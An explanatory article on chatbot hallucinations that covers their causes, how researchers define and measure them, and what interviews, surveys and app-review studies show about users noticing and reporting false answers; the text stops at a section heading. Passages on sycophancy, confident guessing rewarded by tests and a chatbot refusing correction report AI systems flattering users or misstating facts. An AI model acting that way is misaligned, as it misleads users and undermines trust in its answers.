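# Chatbot hallucinations as a user complaint, and how complaints shape AI products

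## What chatbot hallucinations are and where they come from

A chatbot hallucination is a false or invented statement that a chatbot presents as fact. General assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini all produce them, as do the AI features in search engines and phones. Each of these products runs on a large language model, a program that learns statistical patterns from huge amounts of text and uses them to write new text. Users complain about the false answers, and companies use the complaints when they test and change their products. OpenAI's help page, *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?*, warns that ChatGPT "might sound confident—even when it's wrong". In late November 2026, *The biggest limitations of ChatGPT* (Parvez, 2026) still listed made-up sources as one of those limitations.

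*AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (Illingworth, 2026) describes one such answer, which the researcher Sam Illingworth received in April 2026. He had asked Claude to summarise a paper he published with Kirsten Jack in 2018. According to the summary, the paper had proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper is a qualitative study of poetry workshops in which two community groups, one in Manchester and one in Bristol, wrote poems about environmental change. The researchers did not study memory, and the 27% figure does not appear in the paper. The summary also gave the wrong year. Illingworth writes that he noticed the invented finding only because the paper is his.

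Monperrus (2026) used the same advantage to build a test, *MonperrusBench*. He asked 29 models questions about his own life, because he could recognise every error on that subject. Most people ask a chatbot about things they don't know, so they are less able to recognise its errors.

### What counts as a hallucination

Researchers use the word "hallucination" loosely. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) found that only 35% of 91 papers from five major conferences with the word in their titles defined it as a confident or plausible error. They argue for a stricter definition, under which neither "I don't know" nor a wrong answer hedged with "I am not sure but maybe" counts as a hallucination. A wrong answer stated without a hedge is more dangerous because it gives the reader no reason to check it. They also surveyed 24 researchers who were first authors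 on such papers, and 23 agreed that the field should distinguish confident errors from hedged ones, though only four had done so in their own work.

Several other faults look much the same on the screen. They have different causes, and so they need different repairs.

Outdated knowledge is the mildest of them. A model whose training text ends in September 2023 will say the latest Summer Olympics were in Tokyo, which was correct at that time. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a hallucination test from Meta, uses this example but does not call it a hallucination, because the answer agrees with the model's training text.

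A chatbot misreads a source when it has the right document but misreports it. Bang and colleagues imagine a document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars. A user asks where the Games took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris, which is the real location but not the one in the document. They call this an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts material in the conversation. An extrinsic hallucination has no support in the training text, as when a model describes the stock of a Hong Kong bookshop that doesn't exist. Illingworth's 27% could be either, since he does not say whether he gave Claude the text of his paper. He reports that invented references have "pretty much stopped" for him since then. He now encounters overclaims, where the summary of a real source turns a correlation into a cause or presents a limitation as a key finding.

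Reasoning slips occur when the model already has all the information it needs. In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3 (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). The model processes text in chunks, here D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than letter by letter. A related model that spelled the word out letter by letter before answering correctly answered 1.

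Deliberate deception requires an intent to mislead, which ordinary hallucinations lack. Partly for that reason, some researchers prefer the clinical word "confabulation", which describes patients who fill gaps in memory with false stories without intending to deceive. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) traces "hallucination" to psychiatry, where it means a vivid perception of something that isn't there, and records the philosophical objection that a language model is indifferent to truth and misperceives nothing. The programmer Simon Willison had little patience with this debate, and in *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them* (April 2023) granted that such systems have no opinions or feelings but still thought "ChatGPT will lie to you" was the more useful warning for newcomers.

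Users talk the way Willison expected. Massenon, Gambo and colleagues (2025), in *My AI is Lying to Me*, collected complaints from reviews of AI phone apps and found phrases such as "wrong answer", "completely made up" and "lie". The complaints they grouped under hallucination included false facts, self-contradiction, off-topic replies and a program stuck repeating one word. Technical training does little to narrow the meaning. Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026), in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, asked 63 senior computer engineering students for examples, which included fake citations, ignored instructions, flattery and a chatbot that kept returning to the same failed solution. One student described a paper summary with "fake statistics", much like Illingworth's. A complaint such as "It lied to me" may call for fresher data, better handling of documents or more careful reasoning, and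 whoever reads it can rarely tell which from the words alone.

### How developers make a chatbot

On its own, a language model has no database of answers, so there is no failed search for it to report. Many of the students instead pictured the chatbot as a search tool that looks up an answer in its database and invents one when it finds nothing.

A chatbot's language model is trained in two stages. In the first, pretraining, developers have the model predict the next word throughout an enormous body of text. After each prediction, the training program slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next word more probable. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any text in a likely way. The model learns from examples of fluent language, only some of which are accurate, and as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out, the text has no labels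 marking statements as true or false.

In the second stage, post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant that answers questions. One of their main methods is preference training, in which people compare or rate answers and developers adjust the model towards answers that people, or a model of people's judgments, rate more highly. This stage reduces some falsehoods, such as conspiracy theories and popular misconceptions that the base model learned from the web, but invented details have proved harder to remove.

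### Why rare facts produce fluent errors

Some false answers repeat false statements in the training text. But Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model would make errors even if every sentence in that text were true. They first made the argument in 2025 and published a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in *Nature* in April 2026.

Their proof turns writing into a yes-or-no question. Take a large set of plausible statements, half of them true statements from the training text and half random errors. Now use the language model to sort them: if the model gives a statement more than a certain probability, count that as "valid", otherwise as "error". The model will sort some statements wrongly. Kalai and colleagues show that the rate at which it *writes* errors must be at least

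2 × (rate of sorting mistakes) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| the number of possible errors, and δ a measure of how far the model's probabilities are off. For birthdays both subtractions are small. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so errors vastly outnumber truths, and pretraining itself pushes δ towards zero. Suppose the model has no information about somebody's birthday. It can then sort true dates from false ones no better than a coin toss, a mistake rate of about one half, and twice one half is one. If it names a date at all, the date will almost certainly be wrong.

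Spelling is different because it follows patterns, and a model that has learned them can spell words that were rare in its training data. OpenAI compares this to learning from photographs of pets. A program can learn from labelled examples to distinguish cats from dogs, but no number of photographs will teach it to tell a pet's birthday from its picture.

Kalai and colleagues estimate how many such facts are missing using a method from Alan Turing. The share of a sample made up of items that appear exactly once approximates the chance that the next item will be one you have never seen. Suppose a body of text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those mentions concern people whose birthday appears only once, perhaps in an obituary. Then the next birthday to come up has roughly a one in five chance of being absent from the text. Their best-known result, which builds on this estimate,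 is that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. Models rarely err on Einstein's birthday or the capitals of countries, which the text repeats many times.

The theorem applies only to arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern a model could learn, and to base models whose probabilities are roughly right. It does not show that a finished chatbot must hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial system that never would, because it answers only a fixed list of questions and calculator problems and says "I don't know" to everything else. Developers cannot avoid the result by cleaning up the training text and adding plenty of "I don't know" to it, since the proof already allows for both.

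Observations fit the theory reasonably well. *PhantomBench* (2026) describes it as well established that models are more likely to fabricate information about concepts that are rarer in their training text. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of research on rare facts, reports that increasing the scale of models improved their average performance, but failures on rare and specialised knowledge persisted. One would therefore expect models to have trouble with a subject such as a little-known study of poetry workshops.

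A model can also get a fact wrong when it has that fact available. Kim and colleagues ask a model the same question in many wordings. If it never answers correctly, they call the error a confabulation. If it answers correctly at least once, they conclude that the model had the fact but failed to apply it, and they call the error a semantic illusion. The name comes from a trick question that also fools people, "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?", when it was Noah who took them. Existing remedies work far better on semantic illusions than on confabulations.

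### Why the tone stays confident

A model can learn tone as a pattern, just as it learns spelling. Thousands of research abstracts share a tone, and a model can reproduce it whether or not it has learned anything about the paper it is describing. Illingworth noticed that the false summary had "the confident tone of an abstract", and that a figure like 27% makes a sentence seem to have been checked.

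A single answer also doesn't show how widely the model's probabilities are spread across possible answers. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January; the true date is in autumn. Seen together, the dates make it clear that the model was guessing, but a user normally sees only one, with no sign that another attempt might produce a different date. Kalai and colleagues likewise asked three chatbots what the abbreviation PGGB meant and got three unrelated, incorrect meanings, including "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth".

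Hallucinations may come partly from how a model separates familiar subjects from unfamiliar ones. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (March 2025) examined the inner workings of Claude. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*, the researchers found that the model declines to answer by default, and that recognising a familiar subject turns this default off. Sometimes the default turns off when the model recognises a name but has none of the details, so it answers anyway. That would explain confident errors about half-familiar people and papers, though nobody has traced Illingworth's case in this way.

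Post-training can widen the gap between confidence and accuracy. Calibration is the match between how confident a chatbot sounds, or says it is, and how often it is right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she forecast a 70% chance. On multiple-choice questions, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after post-training. Kalai and colleagues attribute much of the persistent guessing to tests that give no credit for "I don't know".

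### From a false answer to a changed product

A hallucination rate can count claims or answers. The claim error rate is the share of factual claims that are false, and the answer error rate is the share of answers that contain at least one false claim. The two can differ widely, so a company can report a low claim error rate even when its users often get answers with errors. If ten answers make ten claims each, and five of the answers contain one false claim each, the claim error rate is 5% and the answer error rate is 50%.

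Abstention and retrieval are two remedies that follow fairly directly from these causes. In abstention, the chatbot outputs "I don't know" or declines to state a fact instead of guessing. On a set of hard factual questions, OpenAI found that a model that abstained 52% of the time answered 26% of the questions wrongly, compared with 75% for an older model that almost never abstained. In retrieval, software fetches web pages or documents for the model to base its answer on. Bang and colleagues note that retrieval adds knowledge, whereas abstention only prevents false content. Retrieval also gives the model more sources that it can misread.

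For a false answer to lead to any such change, the person who receives it must first notice the error and report it. In Illingworth's case, it took the paper's own author to notice. The company receives a user-flagged error, which is an answer that a user has reported as factually wrong, whether or not it is. Staff must then work out what went wrong and decide whether to write a new test, adjust the training, add retrieval or change what appears on the screen. Users still have to judge the altered chatbot's answers.

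## What users say about false answers

False answers rank differently among complaints about AI in interviews, opinion surveys and app reviews. Claude users named unreliability more often than any other worry about AI, while the American public put job loss first. In a million reviews of generative AI apps, price and crashes drew far more complaints than wrong facts. Much of the difference comes from whom the researchers asked and how.

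### Interviews with Claude users

The biggest set of interviews is Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026. For one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to be interviewed by a version of Claude, and 80,508 people from 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. The interviewer asked each person a fixed list of questions and adapted its follow-ups to the replies. One question was whether AI could develop in any way "contrary to your vision or what you value".

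Anthropic then had Claude sort the replies by type of worry. Unreliability came first at 26.7%, ahead of jobs and the economy at 22.3% and the loss of human autonomy at 21.9%. The unreliability category covers hallucinations, inaccuracy, fake citations and the work of checking answers.

Unreliability was the most common concern, raised by 26.7% of people. Each reply could count under several concerns, and people raised 2.3 on average. Anthropic notes that for many who mentioned unreliability, it was one worry among others. It was not clearly the concern people felt most deeply, since worry about jobs was the best predictor of how a person felt about AI in general.

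The question was also about the future, so somebody who received a fake citation last week might not mention it. In a separate measure that came closer to experience, Anthropic searched whole interviews for people who described unreliability getting in the way of good decisions. It found 37%, including 29% who had seen this happen and 8% who expected it. "Seen" covers anything people observed directly, but not news reports. The wider search probably explains why 37% is higher than 26.7%.

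Anthropic compared five benefits of AI with five matching harms that people described in interviews. Only 22% described AI as a help with decisions, and this was the only benefit that fewer people mentioned than its matching harm, false answers. Most of those who mentioned false answers had already encountered them. By contrast, 18% talked about losing work or income to AI, but most of them were describing something they expected, and only 4% of all interviewees had seen it happen. One American researcher described getting caught in "a large, slow hallucination", a series of answers that were consistent with each other and confidently wrong.

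Nearly half of the lawyers had experienced unreliability firsthand. Although they had the most to complain about, they also reported the highest rates of real benefit to their decisions. Lawyers may be well placed to catch errors because somebody in a legal case will usually look up a citation, but Anthropic did not test that explanation. People in law, finance, government and healthcare together raised unreliability at nearly twice the average rate.

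Some users complain about the work of checking answers. An American interviewee said that an assistant which sounds sure but is often wrong creates "a permanent 'fact-check tax'", since the user has to treat everything it produces as suspect. Anthropic has no separate count of people who feel this way. It found that 18% described time savings that turned out to be illusory, nearly all of them from experience, but the reasons included rising expectations at work as well as checking. Anthropic's categories are also loose. It presents the "fact-check tax" remark as an example of worry about misinformation, a category mostly about deepfakes and propaganda, although its definition of unreliability mentions the burden of verification.

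The interviewees were volunteers and active users who found Claude useful enough to keep using it. They were unlikely to include anyone who had given up on chatbots because of false answers, which would make the figures too low. But people who use a chatbot every day meet more of its errors, which would push the figures up. The interviewer asked about hopes before worries, and people may have put less effort into the later questions. Anthropic also has a stake in the results, and it used its own model to conduct and classify the interviews. Claude's users are not typical of chatbot users either. The polling organisation Pew Research Center (2026) found that 6% of American adults used Claude in February 2026, compared with 44% who used ChatGPT.

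### Surveys of the public

At almost the same time, from 1 November to 11 December 2025, YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over for Anthropic, including people who never use AI. Anthropic (2026) weighted the results to match the population. Job loss was the most common worry, at 64%, followed by cognitive dependency (losing the ability to think for oneself) at 56% and misinformation at 52%.

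These respondents marked which of 20 possible harms concerned them and rated their worry on a five-point scale. Anthropic counted anyone who was at least "somewhat worried". Its announcement names seven of the harms, and wrong answers from chatbots are not among them. The closest is misinformation, but a respondent who marked it could easily have been thinking of false stories on social media.

A list produces much higher numbers than an open question. Each harm on Anthropic's list worried at least a quarter of respondents. Together with the figures for the top three, this means the average respondent was worried about roughly six harms or more, compared with the 2.3 that Claude users raised unprompted. So although 64% of the public chose jobs from the list and 22.3% of Claude users raised them unprompted, this does not show that the public is three times as worried. A list reminds people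 of dangers they would not have thought of, and they can't choose one that isn't on it.

Survey results also depend on who is asked. In the same survey, 54% of people who used AI at work every day worried about job loss, compared with 70% of those who did not use AI at all. Worry about false answers could well be more common among frequent users, because people have to use a chatbot to get a false answer from it. Anthropic changed both the people and the question between its two surveys, so nobody can tell from them how much each change affected the results.

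Independent surveys reach some of the people missing from the interviews. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Pew survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026, 51% of whom had never used a chatbot. Pew gave these non-users five possible reasons for not using one. Distrust of chatbots' accuracy was a major reason for 45% and a minor one for another 30%. More non-users cited lack of interest (60%) and concern about personal information (54%) as major reasons. Taken together, the non-users who cited accuracy amount to nearly four in ten American adults who avoid chatbots at least partly because they don't trust the answers. Feedback buttons don't record their complaint because they don't use the products.

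Chatbot users seem fairly content with what they learn. In the same survey, Pew Research Center found that 58% of users thought chatbots made them better informed, and only 10% thought chatbots made them less informed.

Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* reports on an August 2025 survey of 5,153 adults. Only a quarter ever got news from chatbots, most of them rarely. About half of this group said they at least sometimes saw news there that they thought was inaccurate, including 16% who saw it often or extremely often. That is well above the 26.7% of Claude users who raised unreliability, but Pew asked about inaccuracy directly and about news in particular. Another 29% of the group were not sure how often they saw inaccurate news, and 42% were not sure whether it was easy or hard to tell what was true. These answers cover only the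 errors that people suspected.

Among people who got news from chatbots, 59% of adults under 30 said they at least sometimes saw inaccurate news, compared with 36% of those aged 65 and over. Younger people may see more errors because they use chatbots more, or they may be quicker to suspect that an answer is wrong.

Health information shows a similar split between light and heavy users. According to Healthcare Dive, Pew's April 2026 report *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?* (Pasquini, Stocking and colleagues, 2026) found that only 18% of people who got health information from chatbots rated it very or extremely accurate, while 23% rated it not too accurate or not accurate at all. Among people who often used chatbots for this, 45% gave it a high rating. Use may build trust, or people who trust chatbots may use them more, and a single survey cannot determine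 which.

Trust figures also depend on whether people have heard of the product. The Reuters Institute's *Gen AI and News Report 2025* surveyed 12,217 people in Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US, and found that 29% trusted ChatGPT, 17% distrusted it and 27% had never heard of it. Among those who had heard of it, about 40% trusted it. Only 3% trusted Claude, but 93% had not heard of it.

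The institute's *Digital News Report 2026* shows that measured trust can vary widely depending on who is counted. Press Gazette reports from it that a fifth of people worldwide, and 6% in the UK, trust answers from chatbots, while 37% worldwide trust the news in general. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports from the same study that 44% of active users trust AI-generated news. A company could quote the 44% figure to appear trusted, or the worldwide chatbot figure to show a need for improvement.

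### Complaints in app reviews

App reviewers choose what to write about, without being prompted by a list of harms. Massenon and colleagues collected about 3 million reviews of 90 AI apps, posted between January 2022 and December 2024. A keyword filter kept about 350,000 that mentioned AI features, using words such as "chatbot" or "answer". A second filter kept about 20,000 of those that also contained phrases such as "made up" or "makes no sense". Two researchers then read 1,000 of these and confirmed 350 as reports of hallucination.

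Massenon and colleagues sorted the 350 into seven types. Factual errors made up 38%, such as a travel guide that said the capital of England was Paris. Nonsensical or irrelevant replies made up 25%, and fabrications 15%, such as a spice called "solar-salt" that a recipe app invented. The remaining 22% were self-contradictions, replies in an unexpected tone, malformed images and endless repetition. Only the factual errors and fabrications, 53% of the total, are clearly hallucinations, so nearly half of what the researchers counted as hallucination may have been some other fault.

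Reviews that reported hallucinations averaged 1.8 stars, against 3.5 for reviews that mentioned AI features without reporting one. Some of that gap comes from how Massenon and colleagues searched for reviews. Their algorithm for finding promising ones added points for negative language, and further points for a low star rating if there were other signs of a hallucination, so a satisfied customer who mentioned an error in passing would have scored poorly. *What Users Value and Critique* (Chhetri, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2025) quotes one such customer, who called an app "Outstanding" but said it sometimes got established facts and simple maths wrong, "so you have to stay on your toes".

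The study's best-known figure is Massenon and colleagues' estimate that about 1.75% of the 20,000 filtered reviews describe a hallucination, but this is only a minimum. They divided the 350 confirmed reports by 20,000 even though they had read only 1,000 reviews. Among the reviews they read, the rate was 35%. The 1.75% would be right only if none of the 19,000 unread reviews reported a hallucination, which is unlikely because the filter had picked all of them for phrases like "made up".

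Whether 35% is a fair estimate depends on how the researchers chose the 1,000 reviews, which they describe in two incompatible ways. In one passage, they divide the reviews by type of app and draw a proportional number at random from each. In another, the algorithm scores all 20,000 reviews and they take the 1,000 with the highest scores. If they drew at random, about 35% of the whole set, or 7,000 reviews, should report hallucinations. If they took the top scorers, the unread reviews should contain a smaller share, and the true figure is between 1.75% and 35%. The numbers per category are suspiciously round (300, 250 and three groups of 150), which weakly suggests a planned draw rather than the top of a ranking.

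The algorithm's reported accuracy does not fit either. Massenon and colleagues give it a precision of 0.65, meaning that 65% of the reviews it selected were real reports. If it selected the 1,000, its precision was 0.35, because the two readers rejected 65% of them. The match between the two 65% figures may be a coincidence. Massenon and colleagues also report that the algorithm found 78% of the real reports among the 1,000. Both accuracy figures could hold if it had flagged about 420 of the 1,000 reviews, 273 of them correctly, but they describe no such step.

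These faults weaken the estimate of the rate much more than the descriptions. The 350 reports are still useful for understanding what people mean when they say an app made something up, but they cannot show how often apps do so. Even 7,000 reports would be only about 0.2% of the 3 million reviews. Reviews are also a poor way to count false answers, because one person may use an app hundreds of times and write about it once or not at all.

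### How accuracy ranks against price, limits and refusals

Two broader studies did not search specifically for hallucinations, so they better show how complaints about accuracy compare with other complaints. In *Understanding the Challenges and Opportunities of Generative AI Apps*, AlMulla, Assi and Hassan (2025) used a language model to assign one topic to each of 1,035,342 Google Play reviews of 171 apps. They checked samples by hand and found that 91% of the labels were correct.

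The most common topic was how well the AI performed, at 15% of reviews, but those reviews were mostly positive and averaged 4.2 stars. Payment came next at 14%, with an average of 2.2 stars. Technical faults such as crashes made up 12% and averaged 2.1 stars. Only 2% of reviews concerned content policy and censorship, and they averaged 2.4 stars.

This study has no separate topic for accuracy. AlMulla and colleagues read a sample of the reviews about AI performance and found that 19% of them discussed accuracy. If that share holds for the rest, about 3% of all reviews mention accuracy, favourably or not. The sample was small, with a margin of error of up to ten percentage points. Still, complaints about accuracy must be far less common than complaints about price, and may be no more common than complaints about refusals. About 18% of the reviews on AI performance reported some limitation.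 If the rate is the same for reviews on accuracy, complaints about it would make up roughly 0.5% of all reviews. More than half of the reviews on content policy expressed dissatisfaction, or about 1.2% of all reviews. Reviews on accuracy may contain complaints more often than reviews on performance in general, which would narrow or reverse this gap.

Chhetri and colleagues found a different order of complaints. They began with 292 apps that advertise AI features, including ChatGPT and Gemini, and used a language model to pick out the 894,000 reviews that discussed those features. The model then reduced each opinion to a phrase of at most three words and labelled it positive, negative or neutral. A clustering program grouped the negative phrases into 15 topics. Unlike AlMulla and colleagues, they let one review count under several topics. The table gives their figures for the complaints most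 relevant here.

| Complaint | Reviews | Distinct phrases |
|---|---:|---:|
| Scanner faults | 62,598 | 13,208 |
| Wrong maths | 36,353 | 6,080 |
| Inaccurate or incomplete answers | 32,040 | 2,930 |
| Price and access | 31,927 | 12,526 |
| Usage limits | 26,359 | 5,203 |
| Censorship | 19,582 | 2,068 |

Inaccurate answers rank fifth of the 15 complaints by number of reviews, barely ahead of price in sixth. Wrong maths, a separate topic, ranks fourth. Together, the two accuracy topics cover between 36,353 and 68,393 reviews, depending on how many reviews appear in both.

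Ranking complaints by distinct phrases moves price up to second place and inaccurate answers down to fourteenth. This is because the second column counts the different ways people described a problem, so if thousands of reviewers write "wrong answer", that counts as one phrase. The number of reviews is a better measure of how many people complain.

Price is a much more prominent complaint in AlMulla and colleagues' study than in Chhetri and colleagues', mainly because Chhetri and colleagues kept only reviews about AI features and told their model to ignore everything else. That would have excluded a review only about a surprise subscription charge, which AlMulla and colleagues would have kept. Among all complaints about AI apps, price is well ahead of accuracy. Among complaints about the AI itself, wrong answers are at least as common as price and usage limits, and clearly more common than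 censorship.

Some false answers are also counted under the largest complaint in the table. Many of the apps solve homework problems from a photograph, and if the scanner misreads an equation, the app may give a correct solution to the wrong problem. One student will report a bad scanner and another will report a wrong answer, though the fault is the same. As with the interviews, the counts depend partly on which part of the fault the user saw.

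### Being wrong, sounding sure and refusing to admit it

"Unreliability" and "wrong answer" can refer to several kinds of complaint. Sometimes the user objects only that a statement is false, as with the capital of England. The user of the travel guide needed a correct fact, and better information or better use of it would have resolved the complaint.

The American who complained of a "fact-check tax" also objected to the tone of the answers. If a chatbot gets one answer in ten wrong and all ten sound equally certain, the user has to check all ten to find the bad one. If the wrong answer came with a warning, the user could check that one and rely on the rest. This is a complaint about calibration, and a company could reduce it without making the answers more accurate.

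A Brazilian employee told Anthropic's interviewer about a different annoyance, a chatbot that kept repeating a false answer after being corrected. The employee had to take photographs to convince the chatbot that it was wrong, and compared this to arguing with somebody "who wouldn't admit their mistake". The employee already knew the truth, so didn't need the chatbot to hedge its answer.

None of these studies counts the three grievances separately. Anthropic put the Brazilian employee's remark under unreliability, together with hallucinations and fake citations. Massenon and colleagues' seven types describe what was wrong with the output, and none covers false confidence or a refusal to accept correction. A product team that relied on these counts would know that people were unhappy about false answers, but not how many mainly wanted better facts and how many wanted a less certain tone.

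The complaint about stubbornness is also the hardest to act on, because some users who insist on a correction are wrong themselves. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, worried 10.8% of Anthropic's interviewees, close to the 11.7% who found AI too restricted. One interviewee said that Claude had reinforced an inaccurate view of family problems and should have been more critical. A chatbot that gave in to every objection would have served this person even worse, though it would have spared the Brazilian employee the photographs.

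## How users notice and report errors, and what goes unreported

Few people contest a false answer as persistently as the Brazilian employee with the photographs. Many never notice the error or don't report it. When users do report one, staff may not realise that the complaint is about a fact, or may fail to find the cause. Some kinds of error are missed at one of these stages much more often than others.

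As an example with invented numbers, suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 false answers in a week. In 1,000 of them the error is obvious, such as the wrong capital of England, and users notice half of these errors. In the other 9,000 the error is hidden, such as the wrong year for a little-known study, and users notice 5%. Users report 4% of the errors they notice of either kind.

| Invented example | Obvious errors | Hidden errors |
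|---|---:|---:|
| False answers | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Noticed | 500 | 450 |
| Reported | 20 | 18 |

Hidden errors are nine times as common as obvious ones, but the company receives slightly fewer reports of them. If engineers remove every obvious error, reports fall by more than half, from 38 to 18, but false answers fall by only a tenth. To calculate how many errors remain, the company would have to divide the number of reports by the share of errors users notice and the share of those they report (18 ÷ 0.05 ÷ 0.04 = 9,000). It can't work out the share noticed from its reports, because users leave no record of the errors they miss.

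### How well people detect false answers

For *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) surveyed 115 people in August 2025, most of them in Germany, the UK and Switzerland. Participants judged 15 short pieces of chatbot advice on health problems such as heartburn and chest pain. Ten pieces were accurate and five were inaccurate. On average, 58% of participants rejected the inaccurate advice, 23% accepted it and the rest were neutral. Acceptance varied widely by topic, with 11% accepting the inaccurate advice about heartburn and 36% accepting the inaccurate advice about a headache with disturbed vision.

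Participants also rated their own ability to understand health information, and this rating did not predict how much they trusted the advice. This is limited evidence that expertise doesn't help, because the analysis measured trust across all 15 scenarios and did not test whether people with high ratings were better at telling good advice from bad. Denecke and Gabarron also decided which advice was accurate without asking a clinician.

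Waldock, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Which curriculum components do medical students find most helpful*, showed 148 final-year medical students in London how GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, had answered ten exam questions. Five of the answers were wrong. On average, 71% of the students who responded caught each wrong answer, with a range of 59% to 83%. Only 57% on average recognised the correct answers as correct.

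The students rejected 43% of the correct answers, so part of their success with the wrong ones must have come from general suspicion, since a student who called everything wrong would have caught all five errors. Some students also judged answers correctly but gave vague or inaccurate explanations. When Waldock and colleagues excluded them, the median share who judged an answer correctly fell from 61% to 56%. They ran the quiz in January 2024, about eight weeks before the students' final exams, and fewer students responded as it went on.

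Both experiments probably overstate how well people notice errors. The researchers asked participants outright whether each answer was accurate, and nobody asks people that when they look up a symptom at home.

Evidence from less guarded use is thinner. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) checked the facts in a sample of 50 chatbot responses that people had received and compared with alternatives. Most were about recommendations, feelings or opinions. Only 12 made factual claims, and nine of those contained at least one error, though 12 responses are far too few to give an error rate for chatbots in general. Most of the errors were plausible, such as a slightly wrong number or an invented book title attributed to a real author. In two cases the user preferred the option with the most mistakes. Another user, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the chatbot until it hallucinated.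 As with Illingworth's invented finding, the person who caught the error knew the subject well.

Frequent users also cite a lack of expertise as an obstacle to checking chatbot output. Anthropic's *How people check Claude's work*, published in September 2026, reports how 129 people who had signed up for the company's AI courses judged Claude's output. The 62 who named an obstacle mentioned lack of subject knowledge most often, though Anthropic had expected time pressure to come first. One participant watched gardening videos to learn enough to judge Claude's gardening advice.

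Surveys also miss the errors that people don't notice. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of participants said they had experienced hallucinations, 18% said they had not and 14% were unsure. One unsure participant wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected". The 18% could also have been affected without noticing.

### How often people check sources

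Someone who doesn't know a subject can still look up the answer. Illingworth estimates that it takes about two minutes to open a source and check a figure, and perhaps ten to read around it.

Many people go by their impression of the answer instead. When Shoufan and Esmaeil asked their engineering students how they identified hallucinations, 46% of the useful comments described a check. The rest described warning signs, such as an answer that seemed illogical, ran too long or came without sources. A reader relying on these signs would notice nonsense but not a plausible false statistic. About 30% of the checks used the same chatbot, for instance by asking the question again to see whether the answer changed. That can expose a guess, as it did when DeepSeek gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, but not an error that the model repeats every time.

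In Anthropic's interviews, 51% of participants described checking Claude's work against something outside the conversation, such as a source document, a software test or another person. They were volunteers, mostly daily users, describing their own habits. Observed checking was less thorough in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), where ten specialists tested a system that answers questions about research papers. All ten compared its answers with the papers, but only one set out to check the citations. The others came across wrong citations by accident.

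To find errors by checking, users also have to check the answers that contain them. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) recorded how often participants clicked on links and searched the web while using a language model's answers to make decisions. When the answers came without a display of uncertainty, there was no significant difference between how much participants checked wrong answers and how much they checked right ones. Some displays of uncertainty did lead participants to check wrong answers more, as the later section on warnings discusses.

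Users may be less likely to check a chatbot's work when it looks finished. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 Claude conversations from one week in January 2026. When Claude produced something like a document or an app, the share of conversations in which users checked facts was 3.7 percentage points lower, and users were also less likely to ask Claude to explain its reasoning. But Anthropic could see only what people typed, so it would have missed checks made outside the chat, such as running the code or showing the draft to a colleague.

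Illingworth suspects that people stop looking for mistakes as mistakes become rarer. If he is right, when a company makes its chatbot more accurate, users will notice a smaller share of the remaining errors. Reports would then fall faster than errors, and the improvement would look bigger than it was.

### Why people who notice an error stay silent

In *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 chatbot users about what they do when a conversation goes wrong. Eleven used chatbots for demanding work such as coding and research. The other five, who included schoolteachers and retired people, used them for everyday questions.

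The experienced users mostly tried to get their own task done by repeating the request, starting a new chat, switching to another chatbot or finishing the job themselves. One said that "explaining why [a response is wrong] is hard", and several gave up after a few failed corrections. The inexperienced users tended to abandon the conversation, and one had not known they could give feedback. This is sensible for the user, because a new chat may produce the right answer within seconds, while a report to the company will help other people later, if at all.

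Users rarely press feedback buttons. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied 372 Google developers who used an internal coding assistant over nine weeks in 2025. The developers gave a thumbs up or down to around 200 of about 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), users of a website that reviews research papers with AI voted on 2.5% of 27,587 comments and voted 1.0% of them down.

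Neither figure is the share of noticed errors that people report, which was 4% in the invented example. The researchers divided by all answers, most of which presumably had nothing wrong with them. The Google study does allow a rough upper limit on how often developers reported dissatisfaction of any kind. Nam and colleagues used a language model to judge the mood of the developer's next message after each answer, and it classed about 7% of all turns as negative, or roughly 2,500. Even if all 200 ratings had been a thumbs down on one of those turns, developers would have pressed the button for only about 8% of the answers that visibly annoyed them. These were professionals using their employer's own tool, so the rate for a consumer chatbot could be very different.

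People who press the feedback button are also unusual. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of Claude conversations that used thumbs data, warns that these users select themselves. They may be more likely to rate answers that were notably good or bad. An answer with a plausible wrong date wouldn't stand out either way to someone who believes it.

### Where complaints go

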